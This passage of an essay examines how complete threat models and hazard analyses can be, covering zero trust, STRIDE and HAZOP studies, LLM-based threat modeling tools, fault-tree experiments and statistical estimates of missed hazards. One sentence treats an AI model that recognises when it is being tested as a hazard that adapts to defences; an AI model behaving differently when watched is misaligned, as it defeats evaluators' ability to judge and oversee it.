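If some attacks will succeed whatever the threat model contains, it makes sense to plan for an intruder who is already inside. Security engineers call this *assuming breach*. Companies used to put a barrier around their network and trust most of what was behind it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organisations to assume that an attacker is present in their network and to trust it no more than anyone else's. A computer gets no special access for being connected at head office. A policy engine decides on each request, based on who is asking and the condition of their device, and grants only the access that the task needs.

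Suppose a thief steals a payroll clerk's password by a method nobody had listed. On a network that gives broad access to anyone who has logged in, he might go on to reach the design files and the backups. Under a well-run zero trust system, he can reach only what the clerk can reach, and an unusual request may raise an alarm. Like the tank's relief valve, this protection works regardless of how the problem started.

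Assuming breach makes it much less harmful to miss a way in, but the defenders still need a list of what could go wrong afterwards. They have to know what an intruder could do with each account and which accounts should have access to what. NIST's publication also describes threats to zero trust systems themselves, including someone subverting the policy engine. Whoever controls the engine can approve their own requests, so many of the protections share a common cause of failure.

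### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley, of Microsoft Research, thinks that claims of insecurity have a problem too. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, since an attack may not have happened yet. So nobody can refute the claim that a system is insecure by observation. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who says that the password will be guessed can always reply that it will happen later. The claim can be refuted if it includes a deadline.

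Claims that a measure is *necessary* have the same defect. For example, to refute the claim that an account is secure only if its owner changes the password regularly, someone would have to find a secure account whose password never changes, and nobody can observe that an account is secure. Claims that a measure is *sufficient* can be refuted. One correct guess would refute the claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe against guessing.

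A claim that a threat model is complete implies that no attack will succeed once the defenders have dealt with every threat it lists, so it can be wrong in a way that people will notice. A sceptic who replies only that the list must be missing something takes no such risk. The sceptic may well be right, as the history of timing attacks suggests, but the reply is uninformative unless it specifies a kind of attack, a period or a probability.

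Herley worries mostly about waste. People add protective measures in response to new attacks, real or imagined, but no observation gives them a reason to drop one, so the measures accumulate. For example, using a separate password for each account is sufficient to stop a breach at one from affecting the others. Someone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts, with random passwords of 40 bits each, has to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi. Herley also cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to users mattered most.

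A commenter on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objected that security is a matter of degree, so the useful question is whether one system is more secure than another. Herley anticipates this in his paper. If people who adopt a measure suffer fewer attacks, that supports the claim that it helps. But if they suffer just as many, its defenders can say that it is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that has not sunk, or that attackers are using an easier route for now. He recommends stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. This would help with many measures, although a condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to test.

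*Guarantees in Security* (2024) suggests that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account, with people looking for counterexamples and revising the claims when they find one. This approach is sensible for claims of sufficiency, including a claim that a threat model is complete. It helps less with claims of necessity because, as Herley argues, no one could ever observe a counterexample to them.

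Herley may also set too high a standard for evidence, which can make a claim less probable without refuting it. If a company with millions of customers found over several years that those with short passwords lost their accounts no more often than the rest, it would have a good reason to stop requiring long ones. That reason would hold only while attackers kept using the same methods, so the company would have to keep checking.

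### How many known threats do people miss?

Microsoft's STRIDE is a popular method for finding threats. Its name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst draws a diagram of how data flow through the system, notes which of the six kinds of threat can affect each element, and then works through a catalogue of more specific threats.

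*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, tested how much people miss when they use the technique. Over three years, 57 master's students in 14 teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. They had lectures on the technique, about 50 pages of documentation and the catalogue of threats. The researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and looked for at least one example of each in each team's report.

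In the first two years, the ten teams on average found 21 correct threats, overlooked 39, and reported five that were wrong. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some security controls and did slightly worse. Across the study, teams overlooked 64–69% of the threats, and 19–24% of the threats they reported were wrong.

Individual teams' results differed widely from the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed only two, but it had chosen the smallest part of the system to analyse and also reported the most wrong threats, 15. Another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, while teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to find more. A team's sense that it has finished is apparently poor evidence of completeness.

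These were students, and professionals might do better. But the test was lenient in one respect, because it counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue the students had in front of them. In the two categories with the most omissions, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and they suspect that the sheer number of entries overwhelmed people. Combining the teams' lists would help if they missed different threats. Three teams that each find 36% would together find about 74% if their omissions were independent.

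### Threat models from language models

A language model can work through a long catalogue without fatigue, so it might remedy this kind of omission. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which used the language model GPT-5. They needed systems with known flaws, so they chose two applications that programmers had deliberately made vulnerable for training and testing. They gave the tool diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list of 70 known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, an expert then judged whether at least one threat identified by the tool described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

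In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from fixed rules. The Microsoft tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in one application's AI customer support, as one would expect from rules that predate the technology. More information did not always help ThreMoLIA. On the larger application, which had 63 vulnerabilities, it covered 46 from the diagram alone, 54 with some documentation and 52 with more. The last two runs together covered 58, so each found vulnerabilities that the other missed.

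These results are promising, but Adamov and colleagues built the tool they were testing and used only two applications. They also did not count irrelevant threats against it, on the grounds that there is "no theoretical upper limit" to the number of valid threats. A tool that produces a very long list will score well on such a test. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers renamed them to reduce any effect on the results.

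Other comparisons are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six such tools with the work of human novices and experts on two biometric authentication systems. The tools performed relatively poorly, especially on the threats that experts identify. Newer language models may do better. But the studies disagree partly because one counts known flaws in test applications and the other counts what experts wrote down.

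The score also depends on how strictly one counts matches. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), a generated threat model fully covered five of 11 hidden threats and partly covered the other six. That is 45% if only full matches count and 100% if partial matches count too. As with lists of hazards, the figure means little unless the reader knows the level of detail used for counting.

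### What security engineers still claim

Security engineers still make some claims of completeness, but limit them to stated policies and assumptions. Even the Orange Book did not guarantee that an A1 system would resist every attack, since its proofs concerned a stated policy, mostly about secrecy. Under its successor, the international Common Criteria, a developer explicitly states the threats and assumptions, and evaluators check the product against that statement. Cryptographers still publish proofs that rule out whole classes of attack if their assumptions hold.

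The absolute claim survives mainly as an ideal. Herley quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider's 2011 definition, under which a secure system must withstand all possible attacks, even those its defenders don't know about. Nobody could observe that a system meets this definition. In practice, the standard is more modest. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) cites four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack that are meant to guide the whole threat modeling process, and the last is whether "we" did "a good enough job".

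Safety engineers also have to consider attackers. The Lewis group included acts of violence among the events that could start a reactor accident, and the NRC gives nuclear plants a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers they must be able to defeat. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that attackers could not force open, on the assumption that an attacker would be in the cabin. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and flew the airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

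The important distinction is therefore between hazards that respond to the defences and hazards that don't, and one plant can have both. An AI model that recognises when people are testing it may belong with the first kind. Inspection records can support a claim that a tank's wall will not rust through this year, because rust does not change its course in response to inspections. A claim about saboteurs has to specify what they know, what they can reach and who might be helping them. Engineers can also favour protections that give an opponent few ways to interfere. A spring-loaded relief valve will open whatever an intruder does to the plant's computers, though someone standing next to it could still jam it shut.

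## How many hazards and causes analyses have missed

The student teams that used STRIDE overlooked about two-thirds of the threats in a catalogue. The researchers could calculate that figure only because they had the catalogue, but safety engineers seldom have a full list of a plant's hazards to check an analysis against. Researchers have used substitutes, such as hazards found later in the same plant, a second team's list, or accident reports. These have gaps too, and hazards that nobody has found yet don't count as missed, so most of the resulting percentages make the analysis look more complete than it was.

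### A chemical plant from drawings to start-up

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) wrote that an analyst should know which types of hazard he has found and which he has not investigated. Taylor worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, which analysed a new chemical plant with the company Grindsted Products while engineers were still designing it. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes what they found and missed.

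The unit, with a capacity of about 5,000 litres, separated methanol from a urethane product one batch at a time. The main danger was a release of methanol, which is poisonous and catches fire easily. The team wanted a design in which no single equipment failure and no single operating error could release liquid or put a vessel under too much pressure. They used four methods as the work progressed:

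1. In a version of HAZOP, they took each vessel in turn and asked what could disturb its temperature, pressure, level and so on, and what would follow.
2. In an *action error analysis*, they took each of 15 operating steps and asked what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long, to the wrong object, or in one of six other wrong ways.
3. They went through a checklist of the ways accidents happen, which draws on about 2,000 accident histories. This took 20 minutes and revealed one more hazard.
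4. Around the time of commissioning, in November 1980, they inspected the plant itself.

Taylor and colleagues counted about 200 significant hazards in the drawings. HAZOP had found 35% of them. Action error analysis brought the total to 99%, and the last two methods found the rest. Commissioning also revealed about 20 hazards that nobody could have identified from the drawings, so they estimated that the desk analyses were about 90% complete overall.

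The 35% is surprising because they considered this version of HAZOP complete in principle for disturbances of the plant. But they did the HAZOP before the operating procedures existed, and a batch plant has no single normal state. A valve that should be open in one step may need to be closed in the next. Analysts who don't know the steps are unlikely to ask what happens if the valve stays open. The figure is a fair warning about doing HAZOP early on a batch plant, but it would be wrong to quote it as HAZOP's general success rate.

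Action error analysis resembles STPA in that both are used to find how an action could be unsafe even if the equipment works, so its result gives some support to methods of that kind. But the comparison with the HAZOP wasn't fair. The team did the action error analysis second, when they knew the plant better and had the procedures available, and they spent about 45 working hours on it, compared with 25 on the HAZOP.

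Some of the problems found at commissioning would have been hard to foresee at a desk. The drain cocks on the kettle's steam jacket were installed where hot water would hit the lagging of another pipe and splash the operator, a detail that drawings rarely show. Another problem was that the drums collecting the residue could overfill. A sensor on the weighing machine stopped the filling when the pointer reached 100 kg, as intended, but residue left in the pipe moved the pointer on to 107 kg. The pointer was then past the sensor, so nothing would stop the filling if the operator pressed the button again.

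Taylor and colleagues also measured *discrimination*, the share of listed hazards that still looked significant once the plant was built. It was about 90%. This is a useful check because a team could otherwise improve its measured completeness by listing every danger it could imagine.

The main weakness of the study is that it stopped at commissioning. Its percentages are correct only if the team had found every hazard by then, and Taylor and colleagues call their work a "Half Term Report" whose success could really be judged only after several years of operation. If operation had revealed 40 more hazards, the 90% would have fallen to about 77%. The study also left out repair and maintenance, which would have covered the case of the fitter in the pressure tank.

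### What a second team finds

Companies competing for the same contract sometimes analyse the same requirements independently, which lets researchers compare the hazards they list. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) makes this comparison for two contractors on a British Ministry of Defence project to develop equipment for a mobile land platform. Both contractors followed the same safety standard, had experienced analysts, and spent almost the same time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours).

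Halfway through the assessment, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. Those 22 were only 39% of the 56 different hazards on the two lists. By the end, the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, or 76% of the 46 different hazards.

The contractors' early lists missed some hazards that look obvious. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. Some differences between the lists were not omissions, because the two designs had some different hazards.

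The improvement from 39% to 76% may also be partly due to how matches were counted. A different auditor matched the lists each time, and the second did not see the first one's results. That kept the second comparison independent, but a more generous auditor would also find more matches. The auditors had to use judgment because the contractors described causes in different levels of detail. Where one had listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, the other had written "human error". An auditor could count that as one match, three matches or two omissions.

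Caseley and colleagues estimate from the final overlap between the two contractors' findings that there were about 47 hazards in all, and that each contractor had found at least 85% of them. The estimate assumes that the contractors missed hazards independently, so if they tended to miss the same hazards, the true total is higher.

The contractors also disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both found. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35, but for two, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as a more toxic material in one design. But a hazard wrongly rated "negligible" can end up with almost as little protection as one that nobody listed.

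### Checking against accident reports

Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by the Finnish researcher Suokas, who measured the success of a hazard analysis in three ways:

- *Reliability* is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found. With HAZOP, it reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when the count included the events that could lead to accidents and the standing weaknesses that made accidents more likely.
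- *Coverage* is similar, but counts only hazards of the kinds that the method is supposed to find. HAZOP scored 89%.
- *Validity* is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the analysis had also found. HAZOP scored 71%.

Validity is the most interesting of the three measures because it doesn't depend only on what other analysts thought of. HAZOP's validity of 71% suggests that it missed more than a quarter of the hazards that had led to accidents. Validity also counts missed hazards that were outside a method's scope, which coverage does not. But Caseley and colleagues' summary gives no numbers of hazards or accidents, so the 71% could be based on a handful of cases or on hundreds. The result also depends on whether the analysts had already read the accident reports.

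In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysis missed over 40% of one subsystem's hazards.

### Do newer methods find more?

Reviewers often blame the older methods for missed hazards. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness and that only a "system approach" can. Taylor's results are a reason to doubt so strong a claim, because his team had also considered its HAZOP complete in principle.

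STPA is the best-known candidate. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari compared it with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP for nuclear plant control systems. He reports that practical experience with STPA has been very positive and that in some systems it found faults that traditional methods had missed.

This is encouraging but doesn't show which method misses less. If engineers apply STPA to a system that others have already analysed, anything new they find counts in its favour, even if a second HAZOP would have found it too. In a fair trial, researchers would give separate teams the same documents and hours, then count the hazards each method missed. They would need several teams per method, since Suokas found large differences between people who used the same one.

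Small changes within a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Before Taylor's team analysed the distillation unit, they had done a HAZOP of the design for a larger plant with similar equipment. For the second analysis, they printed the most common causes on their forms. On the parts that the two plants shared, they recorded 19 possible disturbances, up from nine, and made 12 design changes, up from two. They thought the list of causes was particularly helpful late in a long meeting, when imagination and patience run low. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the same people were analysing similar equipment for the second time.

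### The car that would not start

A gap in a list does less harm if its readers allow for it. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether readers do this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. They describe the experiment again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch of the tree. One group saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. One tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other lacked the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The psychologists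 warned every group in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

The students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Removing those three branches from the tree doesn't change how often they cause delays, so students who saw the shortened tree should have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", six times as much as the first group. They attributed only twice as much. About a fifth of the missing 39 percentage points went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

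Slovic and colleagues then repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been.

In another follow-up, people who saw a cut tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is the most worrying result for safety, because it suggests that a list with gaps can make a system seem safer than a complete list would. *Fault Trees* also reports that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches, so an analyst can change readers' impressions without adding information.

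The experiment compares people's estimates with other people's estimates, not with records of real breakdowns. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three possible explanations for the results: people may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or assume that an official-looking tree already includes everything important (credibility). Ambiguity could account for part of the main result, because a student who thought of a faulty ignition could have counted it under "other engine problems". It is harder to see how ambiguity would make starting failures seem less likely overall, since moving a cause to another branch doesn't change the total.

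If credibility is the explanation, the students and mechanics were being fairly reasonable, but this is little reassurance for hazard analysis, because a manager has even more reason to trust a fault tree by experienced engineers than a student has to trust one in an experiment. Adding a catch-all category, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, makes a list formally complete, but people may still give that category far too little weight.

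### Why there is no general miss rate

These studies can't support a general rule, such as that a good analysis misses a tenth of the hazards, because nobody knows how many hazards there were to find. Taylor used the number his team had found by the end of commissioning as the total. Caseley and colleagues used either the number two contractors had found or an estimate based on the overlap between the contractors' findings. If these totals are wrong, they are too low, unless the lists contain entries that aren't really hazards.

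Accidents don't reveal the true total either, because they are a biased sample. Suppose a plant has 100 equally dangerous hazards, and analysts have listed 90 of them and prevented 99% of the accidents those 90 would cause. The ten unlisted hazards will then cause about 92% of the remaining accidents. An investigator who compared those accidents with the list might conclude that the analysts had missed nearly everything, although they had missed only a tenth. Buncefield and Toulouse are known as failures of hazard analysis because explosions happened there, but nobody investigates the explosions that a good list prevented. Accident records can also understate what analysts missed, because they will probably contain no trace of hazards that cause an accident only once in a thousand years.

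The bias also affects broader claims. In *Unknown Risk*, Lindhout (2019) claims a significant gap between the accidents that chemical companies foresee and the major accidents that happen. As evidence, he cites the nearly constant threat from such accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium over 35 years. This is weak evidence, because the threat would also stay constant if companies foresaw every accident but maintained their equipment badly.

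Like Aven, Lindhout separates risks that nobody knew about from scenarios that experts acknowledged but accepted, for instance because prevention would cost too much. Anyone comparing accidents with earlier analyses likewise has to separate hazards that were never listed from those that were listed and dismissed. The two are easily confused, as the distillation unit shows. In the last days of testing, the team found that a single fault in the controller's output could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. Their records showed that they had identified the problem once before, in general terms, so it was not the serious omission it had first seemed. The note about it was ambiguous, and they had made some changes that reduced the danger, so nobody had finished fixing it.

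The team also recognised that the product could freeze in the condenser and block it, but judged that this was not serious. It happened more often than they expected, partly because the warm water was sometimes cooler than they had assumed. The team had already found both problems, so a better search would not have helped, but rechecking the reasons for dismissing them might have.

Counting hazards can also mislead, because an analysis that misses 20 trivial hazards may be much better than one that misses a single serious one. Taylor and colleagues define completeness both as the share of risk sources that an analysis finds and as the share of the *risk*, measured as expected loss. They report percentages only for the first. The two measures can differ greatly. A student who finds four of the pressure tank's five minimal cut sets and misses K2 has found 80% of the causes, but those causes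 account for only 14% of the calculated chance of rupture.

Finally, some percentages look like miss rates but measure something else. *What We Know We Do Not Know*, by Ebrahimi, Hänninen and colleagues, reports a "coverage gap" of 40.9% for a simplified seat-belt warning system. The researchers started from incomplete and possibly contradictory documentation and used a program to work through every feasible way of filling in what it left open. Many of the resulting states counted as safe under the specification but contained latent hazards, partly because the documentation confused sensors with actuators (a problem similar to the one with the relief valve's indicator at Three Mile Island).

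The 40.9% figure describes how the specification classified states of a model. One missing fact can affect a great many states, so the figure does not mean that analysts overlooked 40.9% of the hazards of seat-belt warnings. The method is still a promising way to find places where a document calls something safe without enough information, although it can only fill gaps that its vocabulary can express.

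| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Successive analyses of one distillation unit, and what commissioning revealed | HAZOP found 35% of the hazards visible on drawings; all the desk analyses together found about 90% of the known hazards | Stopped at commissioning and assumed that no hazards remained |
| Suokas, as summarised by Caseley and colleagues | HAZOP with other analyses and with accident reports | 89% coverage; 71% validity | The summary gives no numbers of hazards or accidents |
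| Caseley and colleagues | Two contractors' hazard lists for one defence project | 22 of 56 hazards were on both lists at the midpoint, and 35 of 46 at the end | One project; the designs differed, and both teams may have missed the same hazards |
| Fischhoff and colleagues | Estimates by people who saw full and cut fault trees | "All other problems" doubled when it should have risen sixfold | Measures what readers notice, not what analysts miss |
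| Ebrahimi and colleagues | A specification's "safe" states with criteria for latent hazards | 40.9% coverage gap | A simplified system; counts states of a model, not missed hazards |

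## Estimating the risk from hazards not on the list

A manager deciding whether a plant may run needs an estimate of its total risk, including risk from hazards the analysts missed. Nobody can name those hazards in advance, but researchers have proposed several ways to estimate how many there are or how often they will cause trouble.

### The catch-all scenario

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, derive the triplets that define risk from three questions about any course of action: what can go wrong (the scenario sᵢ), how likely that is (its probability pᵢ) and what the consequences would be (xᵢ). The risk is the set of all the triplets:

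R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick's "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981) rejects the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, because the formula treats a frequent small accident and a rare catastrophe as equal if their products match. The paper prefers a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had argued that the possible scenarios are unlimited, so no list of them could be complete. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding one more scenario, N+1, which contains everything not otherwise on the list. This makes the list "logically complete", and analysts can then ask what probability the extra scenario should have. Kaplan and Garrick also deny that incompleteness is an argument against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. That is true,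 but some analyses may omit more than others. Engineers had, for example, studied the failures of coal-fired power stations for much longer than those of reactors.

Stating a probability for unlisted hazards is useful because people who read a fault tree with missing branches give "all other problems" too little weight when they have to estimate it themselves. However, it is hard to find a probability that can be justified.

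### No surprises in 500 plant-years

Kaplan and Garrick point out that no scenario in the catch-all category has happened yet, because analysts would have added it to the list if it had. This evidence is always available, and they propose applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, just as for any listed scenario. They don't work out an example, but one is easy to construct.

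Suppose 100 similar plants have each run for five years, and none has had an accident that was missing from its hazard list. If such accidents happen at a constant rate of λ per plant-year, the chance of seeing none in 500 plant-years is e^(−500λ). This chance is 5% at a rate of 0.006 and smaller at higher rates. So 0.006 per plant-year, or one accident in about 170 plant-years, is a 95% upper bound. Bayes' theorem gives the same bound if the analyst starts by treating every rate as equally plausible.

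The bound depends on what the analyst assumes before looking at the record. If she expects about one unlisted accident in 1,000 plant-years, and describes her uncertainty about the rate with an exponential distribution, the same record gives a bound of 0.002 per plant-year. Her assumption has the same effect as adding 1,000 plant-years without an unlisted accident to the record.

The record is also much too short to give a useful estimate of how often rare disasters happen. To show with 95% confidence that unlisted accidents happen less than once in 100,000 plant-years, engineers would need about 300,000 plant-years without one. An industry with 400 plants would take 750 years to accumulate that many.

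The count of zero may also be true by definition. If analysts add every surprise to the list as soon as it happens, the catch-all category is always empty. Suppose the 100 plants had three accidents from hazards that nobody had listed. Once the analysts add those hazards, the count is still zero and the bound is still 0.006. Counting the accidents as surprises raises the bound to about 0.016. This may be too pessimistic, since engineers have presumably dealt with those three hazards. But the zero is good evidence only if the analysts fixed the list before the 500 plant-years began.

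### What the bound leaves out

A triplet also needs a consequence before it can be placed on the risk curve, and Kaplan and Garrick give no method for setting one for the catch-all. If an unlisted accident would cost $1 million, a rate of 0.006 a year means an expected loss of $6,000 a year per plant. If it would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $60 million.

Analysts can partly fix this by defining the category by its loss, for example as "any unlisted accident that kills at least ten people", which sets a minimum consequence. But the record gives the same bound of 0.006 for accidents that kill ten people and those that kill ten thousand, because it contains no accidents of either size.

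The calculation also assumes that the plants are alike. Suppose 99 of them have no unlisted hazard, and the last has one that causes an accident every five years on average. That plant has a 37% chance of running for its first five years without an accident. The average rate across all the plants is 0.002, well below the bound, but people at the flawed plant face 100 times the average risk. Kaplan and Garrick describe a two-stage use of Bayes' theorem for plants that differ. Analysts first estimate how much the rate varies between plants, then update on the record of one plant. If no plant has recorded an accident, however, the data contain very little information about that variation.

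Finally, the bound assumes that the plants do not change. If all of them installed new control software a year ago, only 100 of the 500 plant-years apply to the present system, and the bound rises to 0.03. Plants also change as they age. If a pipe takes ten years to corrode through, records from the first five years will not show the failure, no matter how many plants contribute.

### What two teams both missed

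Another approach estimates the number of missing hazards from the overlap between two lists. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then checks what fraction of a second catch has marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen's 1896 work on fish in a Danish fjord and applies it to any search by two people.

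Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 35, with 28 in common. Team B found 28 of A's 40, or 70%. If B found 70% of all the hazards, its 35 imply a total of 50. In general:

estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) ÷ shared hazards = (40 × 35) ÷ 28 = 50

Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so about three are missing.

Webster and Kemp show that simple estimates of this kind are often too small and come with no measure of their accuracy. Their more exact formula assumes beforehand that all possible totals are equally likely. It gives an average of 4 missed hazards, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the teams may have found everything or missed eight or more.

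All these figures assume that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a plant has 50 easy hazards, each of which a team finds nine times out of ten, and 50 hard ones, each of which a team finds one time in ten. On average, two teams working independently would get these results:

| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the plant | 50 | 50 | 100 |
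| Found by each team | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by both teams | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Found by at least one team | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Missed by both teams | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61, which implies that two hazards are missing, when 41 actually are. The teams agree closely because they find the same easy hazards, and close agreement lowers the formula's estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. If neither team could have found the hard hazards, for instance because both worked from drawings that omit maintenance, those hazards would not affect the estimate.

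The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on equipment and the other on operating steps, their lists will overlap very little, even if together they have found nearly everything. With no overlap, the formula gives an infinite number of hazards.

The two contractors' lists for the British defence project show how unstable the estimate can be. Caseley and colleagues estimated a total of about 68 hazards at the midpoint, but only about 47 at the end. It's hard to believe that the equipment had lost about 20 hazards, since the midpoint figure already left out some optional features that the customer later abandoned. Some hazards existed in only one of the two designs, which reduced the overlap between the lists and raised the estimate even though neither contractor had missed them. The comparison was still useful, because the ministry's project team could tell the winning contractor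 about some of its possible omissions.

The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports closer agreement from its own experiments. At several sites, two equally expert teams did a HAZOP of the same unit, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. If their omissions were independent, both teams would have missed only one major scenario in 400. But equivalent teams are likely to have similar training and habits, so independence is doubtful. Teams that differ would be better for this calculation.

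Software engineers have more experience with the method. They have used it since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reports that the estimates are too low because software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions. In the paper's experiment, filtering the data and applying a correction based on experience improved the result. A software company can gain this experience fairly quickly, because testing and use soon reveal many of the faults that inspectors missed, but safety engineers may have to wait decades to learn how far off their estimates were.

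### The chance that the next report is new

The statistician I. J. Good published a different kind of estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a plant has 200 incident reports, and 12 kinds of incident appear in only one report each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new kind is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%, because 12 of the 200 reports would have described a new kind to someone who had read only the other 199.

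Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. If no input has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the risk that an error remains within the range of inputs the fuzzer can generate. The bound holds because an error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely to turn up than new behaviour in general.

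A fuzzer's inputs may have little in common with what users do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply the same fraction to reports from users who try software before its release. They argue that a developer should care less about how many defects remain than about how many users will encounter one. Ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen.

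The term "upper bound" is stronger than the results support. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, so the method was slightly cautious on average. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the simulated samples, so a developer with one set of reports would have been too optimistic nearly half the time. That share rose with sample size, reaching 89% with 100 reports, but all the data were synthetic.

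Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider defects hidden behind other defects, such as faults that nobody reaches because the program crashes at sign-in. They argue that the estimate already allows for these, because no more users can meet a hidden defect than reach the one in front of it. This holds for software released in its current state, which is all they claim, but developers usually repair known defects before release. Suppose 30% of users report the crash and the developer fixes it. Those users can now reach code that nobody has tested, and the estimate from the old reports doesn't cover any defects there. Safety engineers have the same problem when a new protection introduces new hazards.

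The estimate could be useful for a plant with good incident records, but not for a hazard list. A list normally names each hazard once, so every entry would count as a kind seen only once and the formula would give 100%. Even with incident reports, the result depends on how finely the analyst sorts them. Merging the 12 kinds seen only once into a single "miscellaneous" kind would reduce the estimate from 6% to zero. The estimate also weights hazards by how often they appear in reports, not by severity. An unlisted hazard that would kill a thousand people once in 10,000 years contributes almost nothing to the 6%.

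### Enough scenarios for a verdict

Sometimes a decision requires only good reason to believe that the missing hazards would not change it, rather than an estimate of their risk. This is important for nuclear waste repositories, because their analyses may have to cover up to a million years and no operating record could be long enough to support such an estimate. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) distinguishes completeness, which would require analysts to consider everything relevant, from comprehensiveness, which requires them to consider only enough to reach a conclusive verdict on safety.

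They illustrate this with a copper canister that might face any of six loads, from 5 to 60 megapascals. Simulating each load takes a lot of computing, so the analyst starts with the heaviest and works down. At 40 megapascals, some copper remains and the canister doesn't leak. A lighter load can't do more damage than a heavier one, so the analyst can skip the remaining three without affecting the conclusion, provided nothing other than load can breach the canister.

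Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, propose a general test. They represent the important factors as a network and assign each one a range of probabilities. Where experts disagree, for example, the range includes every weighted average of their opinions. They then calculate the lowest and highest risk consistent with all these ranges. The scenarios suffice if the permitted limit is above both figures, which means the repository is safe, or below both, which means it is unsafe. If the limit falls between them, the analysts have to reduce the uncertainty.

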